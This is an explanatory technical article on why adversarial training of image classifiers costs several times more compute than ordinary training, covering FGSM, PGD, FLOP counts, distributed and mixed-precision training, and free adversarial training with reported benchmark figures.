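# The computational cost of adversarial training and methods to reduce it

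## How adversarial training works and what each step costs

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to resist inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Throughout training, a program generates these altered inputs, and the model learns to give the correct answer for them. The method is one of the few defences that have withstood strong attacks, but it is slow because each attack runs the network several extra times. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Most of the evidence on this slowdown comes from image classifiers.

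### Adversarial examples and the bound ε

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier return the wrong label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs. A single unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Because an image has thousands of pixels, the sum can change a lot even though no pixel moves by more than ε. In their best-known demonstration, shifting a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest amount an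 8-bit image can record changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time.

An attacker with no limits could swap one picture for another, so researchers set a bound, ε, on the size of the perturbation. For images, the bound usually applies to each pixel separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the common bound of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. Some papers write this bound as ε = 8 and others as 0.031. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test images that a model still labels correctly, and a reported figure means little unless the paper also states the bound and the attack.

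Finding a harmful perturbation takes a gradient. Training a network already depends on gradients: a loss function measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights shows which way to move each weight to make the loss smaller. The same calculus gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to move each pixel to make the loss larger. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε:

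x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

Earlier attacks used a constrained optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the current version of the network at every training step. They trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

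They also tried replacing the computed perturbation with random noise of the same size, which takes almost no computation to generate. The error rate on FGSM examples stayed at 86% with one kind of noise and 90% with another. Random noise of this size is nearly always harmless, so the network learns very little from it. The method therefore depends on the gradient, which is also the source of its extra computation.

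### The min-max objective and PGD

A network that resists FGSM may still fail against an attack that takes several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found exactly this at larger bounds: networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to stronger attacks. They proposed starting from a statement of what a robust network should achieve, whatever the attack:

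$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The inner problem is to find, for each image, the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. Ordinary training solves only the outer problem, with δ fixed at zero. Adversarial training normally solves the inner problem again for every image on every pass through the data, because the weights have changed since the last pass and the old perturbation may no longer raise the loss as much. Some methods save compute by reusing the old perturbation anyway.

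Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD-K starts at a random point inside the bound and runs K steps. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the bound. FGSM is in effect PGD with one step of size ε and no random start.

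The training loop, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, give in a few lines of pseudocode, goes as follows for each small batch of images:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation within the bound.
2. Run the altered images through the network, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, move the perturbation by α and pull it back inside the bound. Do this K times.
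3. Run the final altered images through the network, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

To see how many steps of PGD are enough, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients would not find points with much higher loss than PGD finds, though they note that isolated points of this kind could exist. These results explain why people train with 7 or 10 steps rather than 100, and why one random start per batch is enough, since the next pass through the data uses a new one.

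Theory and practice also differ in the third step of the loop. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the whole objective. Its assumptions fail for real networks, because their loss has kinks and the worst perturbation is only approximated, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8. The network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture labelled 95.2% of clean images correctly.

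"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also found that robustness requires a larger network. Small networks under PGD training sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned under ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the paper made the layers ten times wider. The computational cost of a convolutional layer grows with the product of its input and output widths, so making both ten times wider can raise that cost about a hundredfold. The number of attack steps then multiplies this larger cost.

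### Counting the passes

Let F be the amount of arithmetic in one forward pass, which takes a batch of images through the layers to the output and the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back towards the input. At each layer it calculates two gradients, one for the layer's weights and one for the layer's inputs. It needs the input gradient to continue to the preceding layer.

Both are matrix products of the same size as the one in the forward pass. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, multiplying an N×P matrix of activations by a P×M matrix of weights takes 2NPM operations in the forward pass, and each of the two backward products takes another 2NPM. A full backward pass therefore takes about 2F, and ordinary training, with one forward and one full backward pass, takes 3F per batch.

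The two-to-one ratio is approximate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, measured it with a profiling tool and found values between 1:1 and 3:1. Deep networks with large batches were close to 2:1. The low values come from networks that do most of their arithmetic in the first layer, because ordinary training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the pixels and can skip computing it.

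An attack step needs the gradient for the pixels but doesn't change the weights, so the program can skip computing the weight gradients. The backward pass then takes about as much compute as the forward pass, F, so the whole step takes about 2F. PGD-K training runs K of these steps and then one normal weight update, which takes 3F. The total is about (2K + 3)F per batch, or 1 + 2K/3 times the compute of ordinary training.

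| Attack steps K | Attack | Whole batch | Multiple of ordinary training | Multiple by the "K+1" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0 | 3F | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2F | 5F | 1.7 | 2 |
| 7 | 14F | 17F | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 20F | 23F | 7.7 | 11 |
| 30 | 60F | 63F | 21 | 31 |

With ten steps, the attack accounts for 87% of the arithmetic, so almost every proposal for making adversarial training more efficient targets the attack. By the table's counts, even a single attack step with its own forward and backward pass raises the arithmetic per batch to five thirds that of ordinary training. To get below that, a method has to use the same pass for both the attack and the weight update. Free adversarial training does this by computing the pixel and weight gradients in one backward pass.

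The last column follows a rule common in the literature, which counts each attack step as a full training step, 3F instead of 2F. Shafahi and colleagues reason that computing the gradient for the pixels takes a forward and a backward pass through the entire network, much as computing the gradient for the weights does. They conclude that PGD-K training needs roughly K+1 times the computation of ordinary training. Using this rule, they estimate that another group's earlier ImageNet model, trained against a 30-step attack, took 31 times the computation of ordinary training. Counting 2F per attack step gives 21 times. For large K, the rule overstates the arithmetic by nearly half.

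However, 3F per attack step is accurate for a program that computes all the gradients at every step and discards the weight gradients, so the right figure depends on the implementation.

The most careful published count comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran the FLOP counter in the software library PyTorch on their training loop, which uses ten PGD steps, and got 27F per batch against 3F for ordinary training, or nine times as much. The formula above gives 23F for ten steps. The other 4F come from TRADES, a training loss that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack, and therefore needs the network's output on both versions of each image. Their account runs like this:

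- The ten attack steps cost 20F, since each computes gradients for the image only.
- The attack tries to push the prediction away from the prediction on the clean image, so it needs one forward pass on the clean batch, another F.
- The loss compares outputs on the clean and the attacked batch, which takes two forward passes, 2F.
- The final backward pass runs through both batches and costs 4F in place of 2F.

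One of these forward passes is redundant. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the program could reuse the clean output from the attack in the loss, which would bring the total to 26F. This would reduce computation by less than 4%, so there is little to gain outside the attack loop.

### Measured times

Shafahi and colleagues timed ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a large convolutional network. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and 7-step PGD training took 5,418, a ratio of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, ordinary training took 811 minutes, while adversarial training took 2,053 with 2 attack steps and 5,157 with 7, for ratios of 2.5 and 6.4. All three ratios fall between the two columns of predictions. For K = 2, the prediction is 2.3 by the finer count and 3 by the K+1 rule. Going from 2 steps to 7 on CIFAR-100 added 3,104 minutes, or about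 621 per step. If the 811 minutes of ordinary training count as 3F, each extra step takes about 2.3F.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 55 minutes and 10-step PGD training took 2,027 minutes. The ratio is 37, while the formula predicts 7.7 and the K+1 rule predicts 11.

Of the 2,027 minutes, the attack took 1,813 and the rest of the training took 214. The attack therefore multiplied the adversarial run's training time by about 9.5, which is between the two predictions. The remaining 214 minutes are still almost four times the 55 minutes of the ordinary run, although a weight update requires the same 3F in both. This is largely because the times are measured to convergence, and the adversarially trained network needed more epochs (passes through the data) to converge.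 The gap was even wider on MNIST, where 40 attack steps increased the total from 40 seconds to 3,933, almost a hundredfold.

People use "the cost of adversarial training" to mean either the ratio per batch or the ratio per finished model, which are different quantities. The formula gives only the ratio per batch. If a method halves the compute per batch but doubles the number of epochs, the total compute stays the same.

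Zheng and colleagues also varied K on CIFAR-10 while keeping the rest of the method the same, which shows what the extra steps buy:

| Attack steps K | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 93.2% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 785 | 90.0% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 85.2% | 43.6% |
| 10 | 2,027 | 87.5% | 47.1% |

Training time rises almost linearly, by about 177 minutes per added step, but the gains in robustness shrink. Going from one step to three added 19 points of robustness and 350 minutes, while going from three to ten added fewer than 6 points and another 1,242 minutes. Much of the interest in faster methods comes from these diminishing returns.

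### What each measure of cost leaves out

The counts in F are counts of floating-point operations, or FLOPs. They are the same on every machine and suit comparisons between algorithms, but they are a poor guide to running time. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022), a survey, notes that a FLOP count omits how far the operations can run in parallel, the time spent moving data in and out of memory, and the software library. Parallelism matters a good deal for PGD because each attack step starts from the image that the previous step produced. Extra processors can divide up the images in a batch, but the steps for each image must still run in order.

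*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three types of Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and finds that their ranking reverses when the measure of cost changes. Researchers who report only one measure can therefore make a method look better than it is without meaning to.

Elapsed time is how long a researcher waits, but it depends on the hardware and the engineering as well as the algorithm. Wong and colleagues list 7-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 4,966 minutes for the original version and 69 minutes for their own, which is 72 times faster with the same attack in the inner loop. Their version used a faster training schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network. Comparing a new method's time with the older figure will therefore credit the method with gains that come from the schedule and the code.

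Elapsed time also doesn't reflect how many machines were running. GPU-hours do, because they multiply the number of graphics processors by the hours they run. A day on 128 processors is 3,072 GPU-hours. However, GPU-hours don't distinguish an old processor from a new one, or a half-idle processor from a busy one. The research group EleutherAI relates these measures as total FLOPs = number of GPUs × the speed each actually reaches × time. That speed varies a lot. In measurements by Epoch AI, most networks used between 30% and 75% of the processor's capacity, so two runs with equal FLOPs on identical hardware can differ in GPU-hours by a factor of 2.5.

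A longer attack takes more time but hardly any more memory. The processor has to store the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them, but the attack steps run one after another, so each can reuse the space that the last one freed. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured time and memory in a single codebase on CIFAR-10. FGSM training took 1,996 seconds with a peak memory of 1.39 gigabytes, while PGD training took 6,954 seconds with a peak of 1.30. Peak memory determines whether a network fits on a given processor, which matters greatly for large models, but it indicates almost nothing about how much computation the attack needs. Several of the fast methods in the same benchmark used more memory than PGD training, at about 2.5 gigabytes, and one used 3.7.

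These figures exclude the runs that came before the reported one. Adversarial training adds settings to tune, such as the step size and the number of steps, to the usual learning rate and batch size. Before their main experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a set of preliminary models to choose the batch size and learning rate for each dataset size. Their most robust model took more than 10²¹ FLOPs to train, and the whole study took more than 10²², though most of its hundreds of runs served to fit scaling laws. Tuning adds the most compute for methods that work only within a narrow range of settings. A method that uses a third as much compute per run but needs three times as many trial runs saves no compute for the first person to use it on new data.

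## More machines and faster code

The most direct way to speed up adversarial training is to run the same attack on more processors or with faster code. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors to train on ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a 30-step PGD attack at ε = 16 and batches of 4,096 images. Training for 110 epochs took about 38 hours for ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, and about 52 hours for the deeper ResNet-152.

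That comes to 4,864 GPU-hours for ResNet-101 and 6,656 for ResNet-152, or about 200 and 277 days on a single V100 working at the same rate. The trained ResNet-101 labelled 49.7% of images correctly under a 10-step attack, while the best earlier result, from a different network, was 27.9%. Both figures are for targeted attacks, which try to produce one randomly chosen wrong label and are easier to resist than attacks that can succeed with any wrong label.

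### What can run in parallel

Each of the 128 processors attacked its own 32 images. The perturbation for one image hardly depends on the other images, so the processors could work separately during the attack and exchange data only to combine weight gradients before each update.

The 30 steps of each attack still had to run in order. At 4,096 images per batch, one epoch had about 313 updates and the whole run about 34,000, which left roughly 5.4 seconds per update for ResNet-152. In that time, every processor ran 31 forward and backward passes in sequence. Giving each processor fewer images shortens each pass until the processor has too little work to stay busy, but it doesn't reduce the number of passes.

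Extra machines reduce the elapsed time but leave the total FLOPs unchanged, because the same images go through the same number of steps. GPU-hours usually rise, since processors spend some of their time waiting for each other.

### Why large batches reduce robustness

Researchers usually increase the batch size with the number of machines to keep every processor busy. If the number of epochs stays fixed, a batch six times larger means one sixth as many weight updates. Larger batches also give less noisy gradients, which in ordinary training tends to lead to "sharp" minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Networks at these minima often do worse on new data.

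In adversarial training, the batch size can also affect the attack. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using averages over the current batch, and these averages shift as the attack alters the images.

In *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs against a 4-step attack at ε = 2/255, first on one machine with six processors and then on six such machines with a batch six times larger. Moving to six machines lowered robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 40.4% to 34.0%, and clean accuracy by more than 5 points.

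Their remedy gives each layer its own learning rate:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\tau(\|\theta_i\|)}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i$$

θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i, uᵢ for the optimiser's update direction, and η for the overall learning rate. The function τ returns the size of the layer's weights, capped at 10. Dividing by the size of uᵢ and multiplying by τ makes each layer move by a set fraction of its own size (up to the cap), whatever the size of its gradient. With a single learning rate, the layer with the largest gradient relative to its weights limits how fast all the others can learn. Scaling each layer separately allows a higher rate, which partly makes up for the smaller number of updates.

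| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Processors | Batch | Clean accuracy | Robust, 10-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 6 | 512 | 62.7% | 40.4% | 37.5% | 6,022 |
| Six machines, single learning rate | 36 | 3,072 | 57.1% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 1,932 |
| Six machines, layer-wise rates | 36 | 3,072 | 63.8% | 38.5% | 36.0% | 1,960 |

Layer-wise learning rates recovered most of the lost robustness. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the distributed run's accuracy was within 1.5 points of the single-machine run's, and its clean accuracy was about a point higher.

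Large batches do not always reduce robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that a batch of 512 gave 0.88 points more robust accuracy than the default of 128 when the learning rate was increased in proportion. With extra unlabelled images, the largest batch tested, 1,024, gave the best result. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a batch of 128 worked well over 110 epochs and that scaling the learning rate in proportion to batch size helped at other sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images and 2,048 for larger ones.

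These results fit the explanation based on the number of updates, since a larger dataset provides more updates per epoch and so allows a bigger batch. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect after adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. They reached 58.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when training on 12 machines, close to the 59.5% an earlier group had reached with small batches.

### The price of communication

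The six machines had six times as many processors but finished each epoch only 3.1 times faster, so the processor time per epoch almost doubled, from 10.0 to 19.6 GPU-hours. Sending gradients between machines over an ordinary 1-gigabit network took 898 seconds of each 1,960-second epoch. Without that time, the speedup would be 5.67, close to the ideal of six.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this time by compressing the gradients, rounding each number to fewer bits before sending it. Going from 32 bits to 8 cut the data per update to a quarter and the communication time to 592 seconds. They emphasise that robust accuracy fell by only 0.55 points, but clean accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.5%, a large drop for saving about 16% of the epoch time. When they compressed the traffic in both directions, robust accuracy dropped to 34.6% and communication took longer, at 1,091 seconds.

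A faster network worked much better. On a high-performance cluster, communication took 15 seconds per epoch without compression, and accuracy barely changed.

They also proved a bound on how close training gets to a point where the gradient is zero. The bound is a sum of several errors. The error from stopping after a limited number of updates shrinks with the square root of that number, and the error from gradient noise shrinks with the square root of the total batch size. The error from compression at least halves with every extra bit per transmitted value, and an imperfect attack adds a further error. Adding machines increases the total batch size, so it reduces only the noise error and not the errors from heavy compression or a weak attack. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so that each image has a single worst perturbation, but deep networks don't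 generally satisfy this. The bound also concerns only gradients, so it doesn't guarantee any level of robust accuracy.

Machines exchange weight gradients once per update, however many steps the attack takes. With the 30 steps that Xie and colleagues used, the computation between exchanges took much longer than the communication. With a one-step attack, communication took longer than computation, and Zhang and colleagues found that going from 6 processors to 36 only cut the time per epoch from 1,544 seconds to 1,109. Attacks with fewer steps therefore gain less from extra machines. The one-step run on 6 processors was also faster than the 4-step run on 36. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about a point higher, but its clean accuracy was almost 5 points lower.

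### Attacking the next batch during the current update

Training with a one-step attack takes two passes per update, one to alter the images and one to train on them, and the second must wait for the first even with unlimited processors and instant communication. *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes this wait by using slightly old weights. While some processors compute the current weight update, others attack the next batch using the weights from before that update. When the update finishes, the next batch is ready, and its perturbations are only one update out of date.

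Under similar concavity assumptions, the gap between the stale perturbation and a fresh one is provably at most proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the delay. Compared with the sequential version, a delay of one update had no measurable effect on clean accuracy at any batch size from 1,000 to 96,000.

On Google's TPU processors, training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a batch of 32,000 took 622 seconds without attacks, 1,191 with the sequential attack and 677 with the overlapped one. The overlapped method still computes every attack, so it saves time only with spare processors to run them. At a batch of 64,000, the reported time fell from 592 seconds to 227, a factor of 2.6. Overlapping two passes can at best halve the time, so something else must have differed between those two runs.

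Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples as data augmentation to raise clean accuracy when training with very large batches. With a batch size of 96,000, clean accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.3%. They state that robustness was not their main goal and report no robust accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether stale attacks produce a robust network.

Extending the idea to PGD would also be harder. To run ten attack steps in the time of a single update, the program would have to keep about ten batches in progress at once, and the first step for each batch would use weights about ten updates old. The bound on the gap grows in proportion to that delay.

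### Shorter schedules and 16-bit arithmetic

Wong and colleagues took a cheaper route and borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast and inexpensive ordinary training.

One technique was a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. They set the maximum for each method as high as possible without making the training loss diverge. Large steps in the middle of training make fast progress, and small steps at the end let the network converge, so training needs tens of epochs instead of hundreds.

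The other technique was mixed precision. Most training code stores each number in 32 bits, but recent graphics processors have special circuits that do 16-bit arithmetic much faster. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method. The forward and backward passes run in 16 bits, while the program keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. The program also multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, which keeps small gradients from rounding to zero, and divides the gradients by the same constant afterwards.

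Both techniques contributed to the 72-fold drop in PGD training time, from 4,966 minutes to 69. The time for free adversarial training fell from 785 minutes to 21. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 50.7% for PGD and stayed at about 46% for free training, even though the new networks were tested against a stronger attack. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 points for PGD and nearly 8 for free training.

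These ratios, 72 and 37, overstate what the techniques did. The older times are for a wider network, and the new runs used the much smaller PreAct ResNet-18. The 785 minutes was also measured on different hardware. When Wong and colleagues ran the free-training code on their own machine, it took 674 minutes, which lowers the second ratio from 37 to 32.

They also recorded how long each fast version needed to reach 45% robust accuracy, which separates the number of epochs from the time per epoch:

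| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, fast version | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free training, original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Free training, fast version | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |

The cyclic schedule cut the number of epochs by a factor of 20 for PGD but only 2.6 for free training. As a result, free training, which had been about seven times faster than PGD, took the same time as PGD with this schedule.

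Each epoch also became about 14 times shorter, and mixed precision can explain only a small part of that. According to *ZeroGrad* (2021), mixed precision makes one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 nearly twice as fast. That would leave a factor of about seven, most of it probably due to the smaller network. When Wong and colleagues changed only the precision on ImageNet, single-step training time fell by 17%, from 14.6 hours to 12.1, and free training time fell by 26%, from 52.2 hours to 38.8.

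These techniques also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training still takes several times as long. *ZeroGrad* reports that 30 epochs of half-precision training on a single processor take 22.5 minutes with one attack step, 33.8 with two and 124.2 with ten. Each step adds 11.3 minutes, which leaves about 11 for the weight updates. Ten-step training in half precision therefore still takes about 11 times as long as the weight updates alone, which matches the K+1 rule.

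### How low precision can hide a weakness

Rounding is riskier for the attack than for the weight update. When a network is confident, the probabilities it gives to the wrong labels are tiny, and the gradient the attack follows is about as small. A wrong label's probability shrinks exponentially as its score falls further behind the top score. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the exponential rounds to zero when the gap between the scores reaches 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 103 in 32-bit.

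If every wrong label's probability rounds to zero, the gradient is zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change. The test then counts the image as a successful defense. Many mixed-precision libraries compute these probabilities in 32 bits to prevent this, but small gradients can still round to zero during backpropagation through the 16-bit layers.

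A large batch can make the problem worse. Training code usually averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. This wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because the gradient's direction stays the same. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with batches of 1 to 128 images. In the most extreme case, a 32-step attack that limited the overall size of the perturbation, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 85.5% as the batch grew, even in 32-bit arithmetic. Switching to 16 bits weakened the attacks at every batch size.

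Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the batch effect without extra computation. Redgrave and Crum warn that this change is harder to make during training, because it also alters the effective learning rate. But PGD training computes the attack gradient and the weight gradient in separate backward passes, so a program can sum the loss for the attack and average it for the weight update.

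Training seems to tolerate the weaker attacks that half precision produces. *ZeroGrad* reports that half precision has no considerable effect on clean or robust accuracy. In evaluation, however, half precision can sometimes overestimate robustness, so *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trains in half precision but always tests in single precision. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, met the same problem with CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. They found 32-bit attacks significantly stronger than 16-bit ones and moved all their tests to 32 bits, unlike an earlier group whose methods they compared with their own. Robust accuracy measured in 16 bits is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

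The newer bfloat16 format covers the same range as 32-bit numbers, so tiny gradients don't round to zero, but it has fewer digits. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 1/255 apart, the size of a typical attack step. Attacks can also depend on the format. In speech recognition, *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) found that attacks computed at one precision lose some of their effect when the model runs at another. A test at a single precision could therefore miss attacks that work at the precision used in practice.

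### 8-bit training and compiled code

Ordinary training can already use fewer than 16 bits. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports training up to 22% faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in bfloat16, with nearly identical loss curves. Published timings of adversarial training in 8 bits are scarce, if they exist at all. For image models, at least the input layer would need higher precision to represent the perturbation accurately. In the common 8-bit format with three fraction bits, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 16/255 apart, twice the usual ε of 8/255.

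Compilers might also save time by merging many small operations on the graphics processor into fewer large ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives a sense of how much those small operations matter. Its method cut the measured time per training step by 31.8% on one language model, almost exactly the estimated saving in FLOPs. On another model the time fell by only 12.7%, less than the FLOP estimate, and the paper attributes the shortfall to fixed overheads such as starting each operation, synchronising and moving data in memory. PGD incurs many of these overheads again at every attack step, so compiling the attack loop might save more time than compiling an ordinary training loop, but this still needs measuring.

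## Free adversarial training with replayed minibatches

Shafahi and colleagues introduced free adversarial training in 2019. It reduces the computation that adversarial training needs relative to ordinary training, which faster code and extra processors do not. It uses the same backward pass to compute the perturbation and update the weights, and it trains on each minibatch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up over several steps. On CIFAR-10, it took 785 minutes, five minutes more than ordinary training, and gave about the same robustness as 7-step PGD training.

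### Two gradients from one backward pass

Continuing the backward pass of a weight update as far as the pixels takes little extra arithmetic. Free training does this every time, so each pass updates both the weights and the perturbation:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

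Here τ is the learning rate, and "clip" limits each pixel's change to the bound. Both gradients use the weights from before the update.

One pass gives only one attack step, and a single step from a poor starting point makes a weak attack. Minibatch replay provides the further steps. The full procedure is:

1. Set δ to zero once, at the start of training.
2. Take a minibatch, add δ, and run one forward and one backward pass.
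3. Update the weights with one gradient and δ with the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the minibatch has had m passes.
5. Move to the next minibatch, keeping δ as it is.
6. Stop after N/m passes through the data, where N is the number of epochs in ordinary training.

Dividing the epochs by m keeps the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 4, one minibatch goes through these stages:

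| Replay | Weights | Perturbation added to the images | Weights behind its latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀ | δ₀, left over from the previous minibatch | θ₋₁, on other images |
| 2 | θ₁ | δ₁ | θ₀ |
| 3 | θ₂ | δ₂ | θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₃ | δ₃ | θ₂ |

The fourth pass also produces θ₄ and δ₄, which both carry over to the next minibatch. Every perturbation is therefore at least one update out of date when the network trains on it, and δ₃ combines steps computed with three different sets of weights. The first replay uses a perturbation made for other images, so m replays give at most m − 1 attack steps on the current images. By this count of attack steps, m = 8 corresponds to PGD-7.

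The steps are also coarser than in PGD. Each step has size ε, so a pixel's perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or ε. It starts at zero, moves to −ε or ε, and returns to zero if the gradient later changes sign. PGD-7 with steps of 2 and a bound of 8 can also produce values in between.

Each pass takes about 3F of compute, the same as in ordinary training. Eight replays of one minibatch take 24F, more than the 17F that 7-step PGD needs for the same images. A run of free training takes less compute only because it goes through the data m times less often. Whether it saves compute depends on whether eight updates on one minibatch train the model nearly as well as eight updates on different ones.

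### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks at ε = 8 with several values of m. For CIFAR-10, they compared these with the published PGD network of Mądry and colleagues, and for CIFAR-100, they trained the PGD networks themselves. They measured the robust accuracy in this table with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
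|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 | 69.2% | 15.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 767 |
| Free, m = 6 | – | – | – | 64.9% | 23.7% | 791 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 | 59.3% | 25.2% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.9% | 17.1% | 2,053 |
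| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |

With m = 8, free training's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was one point higher than PGD-7's, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it beat PGD-7 on both measures. PGD-2 had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than free training with m = 4, but it was less robust and took more than twice as long. Raising m does not increase training time, so choosing m only means trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy, though both fell beyond m = 8.

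Evidence suggests that free training makes networks more robust, rather than just making gradients useless to the attacker while leaving the adversarial examples in place. Raising the attack on the m = 8 network from 20 steps to 100 lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and five training runs gave nearly identical results. The loss also changed most in the direction of the attack's gradient, as expected if the gradient is informative. In later tests with AutoAttack, Pan and Yao measured 44.3% robust accuracy for both free and plain PGD training, although free training's clean accuracy was about ten points lower.

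### ImageNet on four processors

Free training made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible for a small laboratory. Shafahi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs in about 50 hours, or 200 GPU-hours, without mixed precision. Xie and colleagues had used about 24 times as many GPU-hours on newer GPUs, though they trained a larger network against a much stronger attack.

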